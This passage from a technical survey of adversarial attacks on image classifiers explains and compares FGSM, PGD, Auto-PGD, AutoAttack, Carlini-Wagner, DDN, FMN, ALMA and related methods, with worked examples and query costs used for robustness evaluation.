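The table gives the number of queries for a classifier with ten classes, if each gradient of a gap takes its own backward pass:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
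| DeepFool, each step | 1 | 9 |
| FAB, each iteration | 2 | 9 |
| Targeted FAB, each iteration | 2 | 1 |
| SuperDeepFool, each projection | 1 | 1 |
| SparseFool, each 1-norm step | 1 | 1 |

The counts in the last two rows exclude the DeepFool steps that precede them. FAB's second forward pass checks the label before the backward step, and the final search adds three forward passes per start. The exact projections use no queries, and they take much less time than the passes except on shallow networks.

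Croce and Hein count the gradients for all classes as a single backward pass because software can compute them together, but the arithmetic and memory still grow with the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, one DeepFool step that includes every rival class takes 1,000 queries, while one iteration of targeted FAB takes three.

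## Attacks with a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum perturbation length ε in advance and lowers the margin as much as it can within that distance, whereas DeepFool and its successors let the length vary and stop at the boundary. Both start from the same linear approximation, which gives them the same direction.

### One direction, two lengths

Among perturbations of length at most ε, the dual step rescaled to length ε lowers the linear margin the most. In the worked example with w = (3, −4, 0), the infinity-norm estimate of the smallest perturbation is 0.143. A budget of 0.1 gives the step (−0.1, 0.1, 0), which is 70% as long as the estimate, and a budget of 0.2 gives (−0.2, 0.2, 0), which is 40% longer than the estimate.

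The extra length can help when the margin is curved. For the margin 1 − t + 0.2t², the dual step ends at t = 1, before the zero crossing at t = 1.382, while a step of 1.5 changes the decision. But the margin returns to zero at t = 3.618, so a step of 4 ends back in the original class. An attack that takes a single long step checks only the end point, so it can miss a misclassified region along the way.

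### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) linearises the training loss instead of the margin. For image classifiers, this loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative log of the softmax probability of the correct class. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient to the image and takes two queries. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for any p-norm, which takes a step of length ε in the dual direction of the loss gradient.

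With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)) and its gradient is −(1 − p) · w. The factor 1 − p doesn't change the sign, so the attack takes the same step as for the margin. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients of all the rivals, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, rivals A and B both trail by 1, with gap gradients (3, −4, 0) and (0, 0, 4.8). Their probabilities are equal, so the 2-norm attack on the loss moves along −(3, −4, 4.8) and reaches A's boundary at a distance of 0.277. Aiming at A alone reaches it at 0.2.

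The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a deeper network had an error rate of 89.4% on all ten digits and an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, about eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, but the digits are nearly black and white and stay readable.

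Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by counting the linear regions along a line through the image. The adversarial image was in a different region from the original, and the attack's direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. This weakens the explanation, but the count does not measure how much the gradient changes at each crossing, and many small changes may add up to very little.

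Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) provide more direct evidence in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that one step is not enough. They attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With ε = 2/255, the fast method halved the accuracy. Increasing ε to 32/255 barely lowered it further, although a linear loss would have kept rising. Accuracy fell to nearly zero only at around 128/255, where the perturbation ruins the image for people too.

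### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the fast method's single long step with many short ones. At each iteration, their basic iterative method recomputes the gradient, changes every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and clips each value to stay within ε of the original and inside the pixel range. They set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε on the same scale. This gives 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, slightly more than needed to reach the edge of the allowed region. The method was stronger than the fast method for every ε below 48.

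Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin at a random point within ε of the image and repeat the sign step and the clipping from there. Roth and colleagues write the attack for any p-norm:

1. Pick a random point in the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Move a distance α in the dual direction of the loss gradient at the current point.
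3. If the new point is outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. Return to step 2.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading because, in optimisation, the method normally follows the gradient itself, while this attack follows the dual direction. The two directions are the same only for the 2-norm.

For the infinity-norm, the projection in step 3 clips each entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. For the 2-norm, it scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that. The 1-norm has no such simple formula, so its projection needs a separate algorithm. Clipping to the pixel limits afterwards keeps the point in the ball, because x is within the limits and clipping therefore never moves a value further from x.

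### Why short steps cope with curvature

The two-number margin from the previous section shows what the short steps achieve:

g(z) = 1 − z₁ + ½ · max(0, z₁ − ½z₂ − ½).

Its nearest boundary point to (0, 0) is at a 2-norm distance of 1.342, so a budget of 1.4 is sufficient. One step of length 1.4 follows the gradient at the origin to (1.4, 0), where the margin is still 0.05. PGD on the margin, with steps of 0.4 and no random start, visits these points:

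| Step | Point after projection | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (1.158, 0.179) | 1.171 | 0.126 |
| 4 | (1.362, 0.322) | 1.4 | −0.012 |

The gradient changes after the first step, and the attack uses the new one from the third step on. The fourth step brings the perturbation to a length of 1.557, and the projection scales it back to 1.4. Further steps move it along the edge of the ball towards (1.252, 0.626), where the margin is −0.033 and the perturbation is parallel to the gradient, as a minimal perturbation is at a smooth boundary. PGD corrects its direction because each projection shrinks the old part of the perturbation and each step adds some of the current gradient, whereas DeepFool has no comparable mechanism.

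Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect in trained networks. As the budget grew, the perturbations from PGD resembled the gradient at the original image less, and some pointed against it.

Short steps do not help when the margin flattens in every direction, or when a hill in the margin separates the starting point from the boundary. In the one-number network from the first section, the boundary is at −1, but the slope at 0 leads to the right. With a budget of 1.5, an attack from 0 ends at 1.5 with a margin of 0.5, however short its steps. A random start has a one-in-three chance of landing to the left of −0.5, where the slope leads to the boundary. Ten random starts would all fail only about 2% of the time.

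For real networks, random starts seem to matter less than this example suggests. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball but had very similar losses. They concluded, too optimistically, that an attack limited to gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. Their experiments used cross-entropy on networks where its gradients were informative, and later gradient-only attacks have found many adversarial inputs that PGD missed on other networks.

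### The Frank-Wolfe attack

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for constrained optimisation, avoids the projection. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the fixed-budget problem. At each step, the algorithm linearises the loss at the current point and finds the best point v in the ball for this linear function. This is the linearised fixed-budget problem, so v is x plus a dual step of length ε, computed with the current gradient. The attack then moves a fraction γ of the way from the current point to v. Both points are in the ball, which is convex, so the new point is too.

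For the infinity-norm, with r as the current perturbation and m as the gradient of a loss that the attack wants to lower, the update is

new r = (1 − γ) · r − γ · ε · sign(m).

With γ = 1, a single iteration is the fast gradient sign method. With smaller values, the factor 1 − γ shrinks the existing perturbation at each iteration. If γ is 0.1 and the gradient's signs never change, the perturbation has only 65% of the permitted size after ten iterations. The attack can therefore succeed with less than the full budget, whereas PGD tends to end at the edge of the ball. In practice, Chen and colleagues replace m with a running average of past gradients, which makes the direction steadier.

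The algorithm can also use the Frank-Wolfe gap to test whether it has finished. The gap is the largest decrease in the linearised loss available within the ball, and equals ε times the q-norm of the gradient at x + r, plus the inner product of that gradient with r. Hölder's inequality implies that the gap is never negative. If the gradient is not zero, the gap is zero only when r is a dual step of length ε for the gradient at x + r. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations if the loss is smooth. When the gap is small, no small move looks useful, but a much better point may still exist elsewhere in the ball.

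The inner step takes time proportional to the number of pixel values, according to the survey *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021). This is a clear advantage for the 1-norm, where the dual step changes one pixel value and the projection is awkward. Ten iterations from the original image therefore change at most ten values.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares Frank-Wolfe with PGD under the 1-norm. On a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network, ten Frank-Wolfe iterations reduced accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% by changing an average of 2.8 values per image. PGD changed nearly all 3,072 values and reduced accuracy only to 94.19%. However, the budget was 64/255, a quarter of the range of one pixel value, while the usual 1-norm budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. The PGD result is so weak that the implementation probably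 did not follow the 1-norm's dual direction. The comparison therefore shows how well a dual step uses a tiny budget, but not which attack is stronger at normal budgets.

Frank-Wolfe was about 100 times faster than PGD on this network, but on a larger vision transformer, five iterations of Frank-Wolfe took 1.94 seconds, compared with 2.09 for PGD. Both attacks need the same passes through the network, so most of the hundredfold gap must come from something other than the algorithm.

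### Auto-PGD

PGD requires a choice of step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. A sign step always has the same length, so PGD can jump back and forth across the best point without settling on it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, add that PGD runs the same way regardless of how many iterations remain or whether the loss is still rising. With their Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of iterations.

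Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the ball from one side to the other. Each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

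After halving its step size, the attack restarts from the best point found so far. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals give the attack time to explore the ball, and the short later ones let it refine the best point. Halving at all eight checkpoints reduces the step size to ε/128.

Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This factor does not affect the sign in exact arithmetic, but if the network is very confident, rounding turns the probabilities into 1 and 0 and the gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any decision. On one CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein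 divided the scores by a constant.

Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

loss = −g / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the scores 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3, the ratio loss is −0.6/2.3, or −0.26, and multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the decision is unchanged and becomes positive once it changes. The denominator also favours points where the runner-up's score is close to that of class c and the third class's score is lower. On the CIFAR-10 network with the vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.7% with cross-entropy and to 44.5% with the ratio loss and five restarts.

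Croce and Hein compared the losses and step rules on 43 networks trained to resist infinity-norm attacks. The figures are average accuracies under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column uses a step size of ε/4 with momentum, the fixed-step setting that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
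| Ratio | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step rule. The ratio loss is only slightly better than the plain margin on average, but it is safer because on individual networks the margin was up to 21 percentage points worse and never more than 5 points better. Auto-PGD was weaker than the best fixed step size on about a fifth of the networks, mostly ones with gradient masking, where very long steps work best.

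### What AutoAttack runs

No single attack works on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Attack | Runs per image | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, one target class per run | 9 | 1,800 |
| FAB, one target class per run | 9 | about 2,700 |
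| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 |

The gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run. The nine targets are the highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted ratio loss uses a slightly different denominator than the untargeted one. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, and AutoAttack checks whether it is within ε. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, so gradient masking does not stop it.

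An image that resists all four attacks therefore takes about 9,700 queries, more than half of them for Square Attack. Images broken by an early attack take far fewer, because AutoAttack runs the attacks in order and drops an image once one succeeds. Scionis and colleagues measured averages from about 180 queries per image, on networks with almost no robust images, to 7,566 on a network where 77% of images were robust.

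Classifiers with random components need a different version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each point and leave out FAB, because the adversarial examples it finds are so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the classifier correct again.

### From a budget to a distance

A fixed-budget attack can estimate d(x) by bisection. The search starts with a budget at which the attack succeeds, tries half of it, and continues in the lower half of the interval if the attack succeeds again or the upper half if it fails. Locating the distance to within 0.1/255 in an interval of 8/255 takes seven rounds. With one 100-iteration run of Auto-PGD per round, that is 1,400 queries per image, compared with two for the first-order estimate of the margin.

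The size of the smallest successful perturbation is an upper bound on d(x), but bisection can make this bound loose. If an attack fails at a budget where an adversarial input exists, the search permanently discards the lower half of the interval, so one early failure can make the final estimate nearly twice as large as it should be. A stronger attack makes this less likely but takes more computation.

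To get a robustness curve, one can run the attack on the whole test set at several values of ε. Scionis and colleagues did this with AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and drew straight lines between the points. If about half the images are robust at a typical budget, ten runs take roughly 50,000 queries per image. To avoid repeated runs, they also built a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε during a single run.

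Regression models predict a number instead of a class, so they have no decision boundary and, as Balda and colleagues put it, "no natural margin". That leaves only the fixed-budget question of how far an attacker can move the output with a perturbation of size at most ε.

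## Attacks that optimise the size of the perturbation

Bisection finds the distance to the boundary by repeating a fixed-budget attack with different values of ε. Other attacks minimise the length of the perturbation directly. The oldest of these, penalty methods, minimise the sum of the length and a measure of correct classification. Most later attacks adjust a radius or a weight at every step of a single run.

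Each attack returns the shortest perturbation it has found that changes the decision. Its length is only an upper bound on d(x), as Scionis and colleagues point out, and none of the attacks can prove that no shorter perturbation exists. Brau and colleagues criticise DDN and ALMA for giving no estimate of how good their result is. In the one-number ReLU network, where the nearest boundary point to 0 is at −1, all these attacks would follow the gradient to the right and end near 3, unless they started somewhere else.

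### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint on the classifier's decision with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r) subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1.

The loss is low when the network assigns x + r to the attacker's chosen wrong class, and c sets the relative importance of distance. For each c, the attack minimises the weighted sum of the loss and the distance, using a version of L-BFGS that handles the pixel limits directly. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients. An outer search then tries other values of c.

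Because c multiplies the distance, a larger c gives a shorter perturbation, until the perturbation is too short to change the decision. The best c is therefore the largest one for which the attack still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest c, which must be a slip. They also note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't, so the method gives only an approximation.

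### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty but changed the loss, the optimiser and the treatment of pixel limits. They put the weight on the loss instead of the distance. In its untargeted form, the attack solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · max(g(x + r), −κ),

where g is the margin computed from raw scores. The constant κ makes the attack aim for a more confident misclassification, and it is zero when the goal is the smallest perturbation. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears as soon as the decision changes, and only the distance still matters.

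Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst, producing perturbations about three times as long as those from the best loss. They attribute this to the softmax function. On average, the gradient of the cross-entropy was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search is therefore about 500,000 times too large by the end, when the search should be shortening the perturbation.

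The raw scores are closer to linear. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example and found that the target class's score was mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. This gives some support to linearisation, but a function can have a high correlation with distance and still give a poor first-order estimate. For example, the margin 1 − t + 0.2t² has an absolute correlation of 0.995 with t between t = 0 and its zero crossing, but the first-order estimate of the distance to that crossing is 28% too short.

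To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v, which can take any value. Clipping the image after every step worked about as well with the best loss functions. The attack then rounds each pixel value to one of the 256 levels in an image file. If rounding undoes the misclassification, a greedy search changes one value at a time until the attack succeeds again.

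Using raw scores also defeated defensive distillation, a defence whose training method makes a network's scores much larger. On one network, the average 1-norm of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Scores this large saturate the softmax, which stops L-BFGS with cross-entropy, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image.

For the 0-norm, Carlini and Wagner run their 2-norm attack repeatedly, fixing one more pixel at its original value each time, until the attack fails. They choose the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change, which is its contribution to the linearised fall in the loss. For the infinity-norm, they penalise every entry of the perturbation r that exceeds a threshold τ, and multiply τ by 0.9 whenever all entries are below it. Penalising the norm itself works badly because its gradient affects only the largest entry. If two entries are almost equal, the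 optimiser reduces one while the other grows, then does the reverse.

### Why the weight is hard to choose

A linear margin shows what c has to do. The best direction is that of the dual step, and after a distance t the function to minimise is

t² + c · max(g(x) − Nt, 0).

Before the boundary, its slope is 2t − cN, so the minimum is at t = cN/2 if that is short of the boundary. The attack therefore succeeds only if cN/2 is at least g(x)/N, which means

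c ≥ 2g(x)/N².

In the worked example with g(x) = 1 and N = 5, the threshold for c is 0.08. With c = 0.04, the perturbation has length 0.1 and the margin is still 0.5. With any c above 0.08, the minimum is on the boundary, at a distance of 0.2.

A very large c also gives the right minimum in this example, but gradient descent has difficulty reaching it. Just before the boundary, the penalty pushes r outwards with a strength of 5c − 0.4, and just beyond it the distance term pulls r back with a strength of 0.4. With c = 8, the push is 99 times as strong as the pull, so the search overshoots and returns slowly. Carlini and Wagner observed that in a network a large c also makes the first steps greedy, so they take whichever direction changes the decision fastest and ignore the distance.

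The threshold depends on the square of the gradient's length, so it varies greatly between images and networks. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed a larger c, possibly because they tend to have smaller gradients, which raise the threshold.

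The attack therefore needs an outer search over c. The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library, runs a complete minimisation for each c. It keeps the result if this is the shortest successful perturbation so far, and uses the outcome to choose the next c. The loop ends after a set number of values of c or when c passes an upper limit.

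Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or up to 200,000 steps and 400,000 queries for one image and one target class. Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, so most of the steps gain little. Later comparisons usually allow nine values of c. In tests by Rony and colleagues, nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each and early stopping took an average of 36,000 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image.

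Carlini and Wagner choose the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, but this does not always give the smallest perturbation. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest one from any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

### Decoupled direction and norm (DDN)

Rony and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their attack, DDN, keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the image and lets the gradient determine only its direction. Like PGD, it raises the cross-entropy loss, but its radius ε changes at every step:

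1. Add a step of length α to r, in the direction of the loss gradient.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the previous point was misclassified, or by 1 + γ if it was not.
3. Rescale r to length ε, then clip the image to the pixel limits and round it to 256 levels.

The radius depends only on whether the network misclassifies the image, so it does not matter that cross-entropy has no upper limit. Dividing the gradient by its length also removes the huge changes in scale that caused problems for the penalty methods, but it does not help if the gradient has been rounded to zero.

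The attack starts with a radius ε of 1 and a step size α of 1, which decreases to 0.01 by the last step. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 so that 100 successes in a row would shrink ε to about 0.006. At that radius, rounding leaves a change of one level in a single pixel value, the smallest change an image file can hold.

Once r points at the nearest part of the boundary, the gradient is parallel to r and no longer changes the direction of r. The radius then moves back and forth across the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the attack gradually tests radii only 0.25% apart. It runs for a fixed number of steps, usually 100, 300 or 1,000, and returns the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation.

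### Fast minimum-norm attack (FMN)

DDN works only for the 2-norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to the 0-norm, 1-norm and infinity-norm. FMN solves

minimise ε subject to ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε and g(x + r) < 0,

within the pixel limits. It lowers the margin instead of raising the cross-entropy. After each gradient step it projects r onto the ball of radius ε, so r changes only if it is too long. DDN always stretches or shrinks r to the exact radius, which Pintor and colleagues found unsuitable for sparse norms because it restricts the search for a good direction.

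The radius follows three rules:

- While the attack has not yet found a misclassified input, ε = ‖r‖ₚ + g(x + r)/N, where N is the q-norm of the gradient at x + r.
- If the current input is misclassified, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, and never exceeds the length of the best perturbation so far.
- If the current input is correctly classified but an earlier one was not, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

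The first rule uses Hölder's inequality, which gives g(x + r)/N as the first-order estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. A dual step of this length from the current point reaches the linearised boundary, and by the triangle inequality the total perturbation is then at most ‖r‖ₚ plus the estimate. The new ball therefore contains a point on the linearised boundary.

The two-number margin from the DeepFool section shows the rules at work:

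g(z) = 1 − z₁ + ½ · max(0, z₁ − ½z₂ − ½).

Starting from (0, 0), with α = 1 and γ = 0.05, FMN in the 2-norm visits these points:

| Step | Radius | Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.447 | (1.408, 0.333) | −0.037 |
| 3 | 1.375 | (1.302, 0.441) | −0.011 |
| 4 | 1.306 | (1.211, 0.490) | 0.022 |
| 5 | 1.371 | (1.253, 0.558) | −0.016 |

The first two radii come from the estimate, and the others from γ. After five steps, FMN's best perturbation has length 1.371, about 2% more than the minimum of 1.342. DeepFool stops at 1.414 on the same margin. FMN keeps improving because every gradient step turns r towards the perpendicular to the boundary.

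FMN follows the ordinary gradient, scaled to a 2-norm of α, whichever norm it is minimising. It uses the dual norm to set the radius, but not to choose its steps. A step of 2-norm 1 spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image changes each value by only 0.018, so Pintor and colleagues start with α between 10 and 1,000 for the infinity-norm, compared with between 1 and 10 for the other norms. Both α and γ decrease towards zero, which dampens the oscillation around the boundary.

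The published algorithm has no overshoot factor like DeepFool's 1.02, so it would never cross the boundary of a one-variable margin such as 1 − t + 0.2t². This matters less for images, where a step can also lower the margin by changing the perturbation's direction at the same radius.

FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first uses ten bisection steps to find a point near the boundary on the line between the two images, and continues from there.

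Pintor and colleagues ran FMN for 1,000 steps, which took 2,000 queries. In 43 of 56 combinations of network, norm and type of attack, it came within 10% of its final perturbation size in at most 100 steps. Most of the slower cases were on two robustly trained digit classifiers.

### ALMA

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, goes back to a weighted sum but corrects the weight at every step instead of starting again. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, minimise

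D(x + r, x) + P(h, ρ, μ).

D is any measure of distance between the two images. The constraint value h is Auto-PGD's ratio loss with the sign reversed, so it is positive while the decision stands. P is a penalty that increases with h:

- for h ≥ 0, P = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6;
- for h < 0, P = μh/(1 − ρh).

The slope of P at h is the current weight on the constraint, and it equals μ at h = 0. After each forward pass, the attack moves μ part of the way towards this slope. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at h = 0.5, where the image is still correctly classified, and 0.44 at h = −0.5, where it is not. The weight therefore rises until the decision changes and then falls, which lets the distance shrink.

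Standard augmented Lagrangian methods change μ only after they have approximately solved the problem for its current value. Rony and colleagues update μ and r together, which saves many steps but makes μ jump. They smooth μ with a running average that keeps 90% of the old value in long runs and 50% in short ones. On one digit, the final perturbation had a 2-norm of 1.71 with the average and 2.13 without it. The parameter ρ grows by 20% after any ten steps that neither find a misclassified image nor reduce h by at least 5%.

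If D is a p-norm and no pixel is at its limit, the multiplier μ at a minimal perturbation is 1 divided by the dual norm, or q-norm, of the gradient of h. Moving a short distance s in the dual direction increases D by s and lowers h by s times that q-norm, and at the minimum the increase in D must equal μ times the decrease in h. The first-order estimate uses the same kind of factor, computed from the gradient at x. ALMA reaches the factor for the gradient at the boundary by repeatedly correcting μ.

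ALMA chooses its first step so that D increases by a set amount, roughly a tenth of the distance expected for that type of problem. It finds this step with a line search and does not use the first-order estimate. The step size stays constant until the attack finds a misclassified image and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. The attack runs for 100 or 1,000 steps and returns the misclassified image with the smallest D.

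The advantage of this approach is that D need not be a norm. Rony and colleagues also minimise CIEDE2000, a measure of perceived colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. These measures have no dual norm, so the closed formula does not apply to them.

### The primal-dual proximal attack (PDPGD)

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) treats the weighted sum as a two-player game. One player chooses r to minimise the sum, and the other chooses the weight λ to maximise it, which increases the penalty for a correct classification. The Carlini-Wagner attack finishes minimising over r before it changes λ, whereas PDPGD updates both at every step, by gradient descent on r and gradient ascent on λ. The classification decision has no useful gradient, so the descent on r uses log(1 + e^g), a smooth function of the margin.

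For the 2-norm, ordinary gradient steps are enough. The 1-norm, infinity-norm and 0-norm have kinks or jumps, so the attack treats the norm separately with a proximal step. After a gradient step on the margin term, it replaces r with the vector z that minimises

½‖z − r‖₂² + t‖z‖ₚ,

where t controls how strongly the step shrinks the perturbation. For p from 1 to infinity, the solution is r minus the projection of r onto the q-norm ball of radius t. The dual norm therefore appears here too, but it shortens the perturbation and does not estimate a distance.

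For r = (0.30, −0.29, 0.02) and t = 0.05, the proximal step for the 1-norm moves every entry 0.05 towards zero, stopping at zero, and gives (0.25, −0.24, 0). The proximal step for the infinity-norm reduces the largest entries to a common absolute value and gives (0.27, −0.27, 0.02). An ordinary gradient step on the infinity-norm would change only the first entry, to 0.25, and leave −0.29 as the new largest in absolute value. Carlini and Wagner used their threshold τ to avoid the oscillation this causes.

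For the 0-norm, the proximal step sets small entries of the perturbation to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Matyasko and Chau also provide a version for colour images that counts a pixel once, however many of its three values change. Scionis and colleagues replaced the 0-norm step with one based on a smoother function, which gave sparser perturbations. They ran PDPGD for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. PDPGD does not need a misclassified starting image, unlike attacks that move along the boundary.

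### σ-zero

The 0-norm is especially difficult for gradient methods, because a tiny change to a pixel value counts as much as a large one. σ-zero, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list among the strongest attacks, replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

r₁²/(r₁² + σ) + … + rₙ²/(rₙ² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, an entry of 0.5 counts as 0.996, an entry of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and an unchanged value counts as zero. The slope is largest for entries of about 0.02 and almost zero for large ones, so minimising this sum pushes small entries towards zero and hardly affects large ones.

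The objective is this sum, divided by n, plus the margin while the image is still correctly classified. After each gradient step, σ-zero sets every entry below a threshold to exactly zero. The threshold rises when the image is misclassified, leaving fewer nonzero entries, and falls when it is not. DDN adjusts its radius with the same feedback. Scionis and colleagues run σ-zero for 500 steps and may repeat it from random starting points. The first-order estimate is not useful for σ-zero because it measures distance in a norm that has a dual.

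### Minimum-norm Auto-PGD

Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to search for the smallest perturbation in one run. The attack still raises the cross-entropy or the ratio loss inside a ball, but each image has its own radius. The initial radius is the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, computed with the dual norm of the gradient.

After a success, the radius shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation so far, and it grows after a failure. These changes become smaller over the run, as in FMN. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so each step covers a similar share of the ball. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example.

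The 1-norm version changes only some of the pixel values at each step and uses no momentum. It projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the radius and the pixel limits, which avoids the errors caused by clipping afterwards.

A run takes 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, compared with 1,400 for bisection with ordinary Auto-PGD. A single failure also matters less than in bisection, because the attack can shrink its radius again if a later step succeeds.

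### What the first-order estimate contributes

Of the attacks in this section, only FMN and minimum-norm Auto-PGD use the first-order estimate. FMN recomputes it at every step until the first success, while minimum-norm Auto-PGD uses it to set the first radius. The estimate requires no extra queries, because the first step computes the margin and a gradient anyway.

The linear estimate mainly helps by giving the attack a sensible starting scale. DDN always starts with a radius of 1. If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.1, DDN needs about 45 successful steps in a row to shrink the radius that far, almost half of a 100-step run. If the distance is 2.5, it needs 19 steps to grow the radius. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would put the radius within 15 steps of the right value in either case. The threshold 2g(x)/N² could give penalty methods a similar starting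 point for c, although Carlini and Wagner's attack searches from fixed values.

Errors in the estimate do limited harm because the attack then tests real inputs. If FMN's radius is too small, the next step adds a new estimate to it. If the radius is too large, the perturbation still grows by at most α in the 2-norm at each step, and once a perturbation succeeds, the radius drops to that perturbation's length. Minimum-norm Auto-PGD is probably more sensitive to an overestimate because its step size depends on the radius, so its first steps would also be too long.

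The estimate is least useful when the margin is almost flat near the image. It can then be larger than any perturbation the pixel limits allow, so the radius does not restrict the search. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients hindered FMN's first steps on the two digit classifiers where other attacks sometimes found smaller perturbations.

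## Measured accuracy and cost

### Queries per image

On a classifier with ten classes, one linear step that considers every rival class takes one forward pass and nine backward passes, or 10 queries. Three DeepFool steps take 30, plus a forward pass to check the last label. A 500-step optimisation, such as a run of FMN or DDN, takes 1,000. These counts depend on the software. A program that runs a separate forward and backward pass for each of the ten classes needs 20 queries per linear step, or 60 for three DeepFool steps, and produces the same perturbation.

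Repeated runs add many more queries. Five random restarts raise a 1,000-query attack to 6,000 queries, and one further run towards each of the nine wrong classes brings the total to 15,000. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack in their main comparison 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points. Each run used at least 1,000 forward passes, so each attack used at least 10,000 per image.

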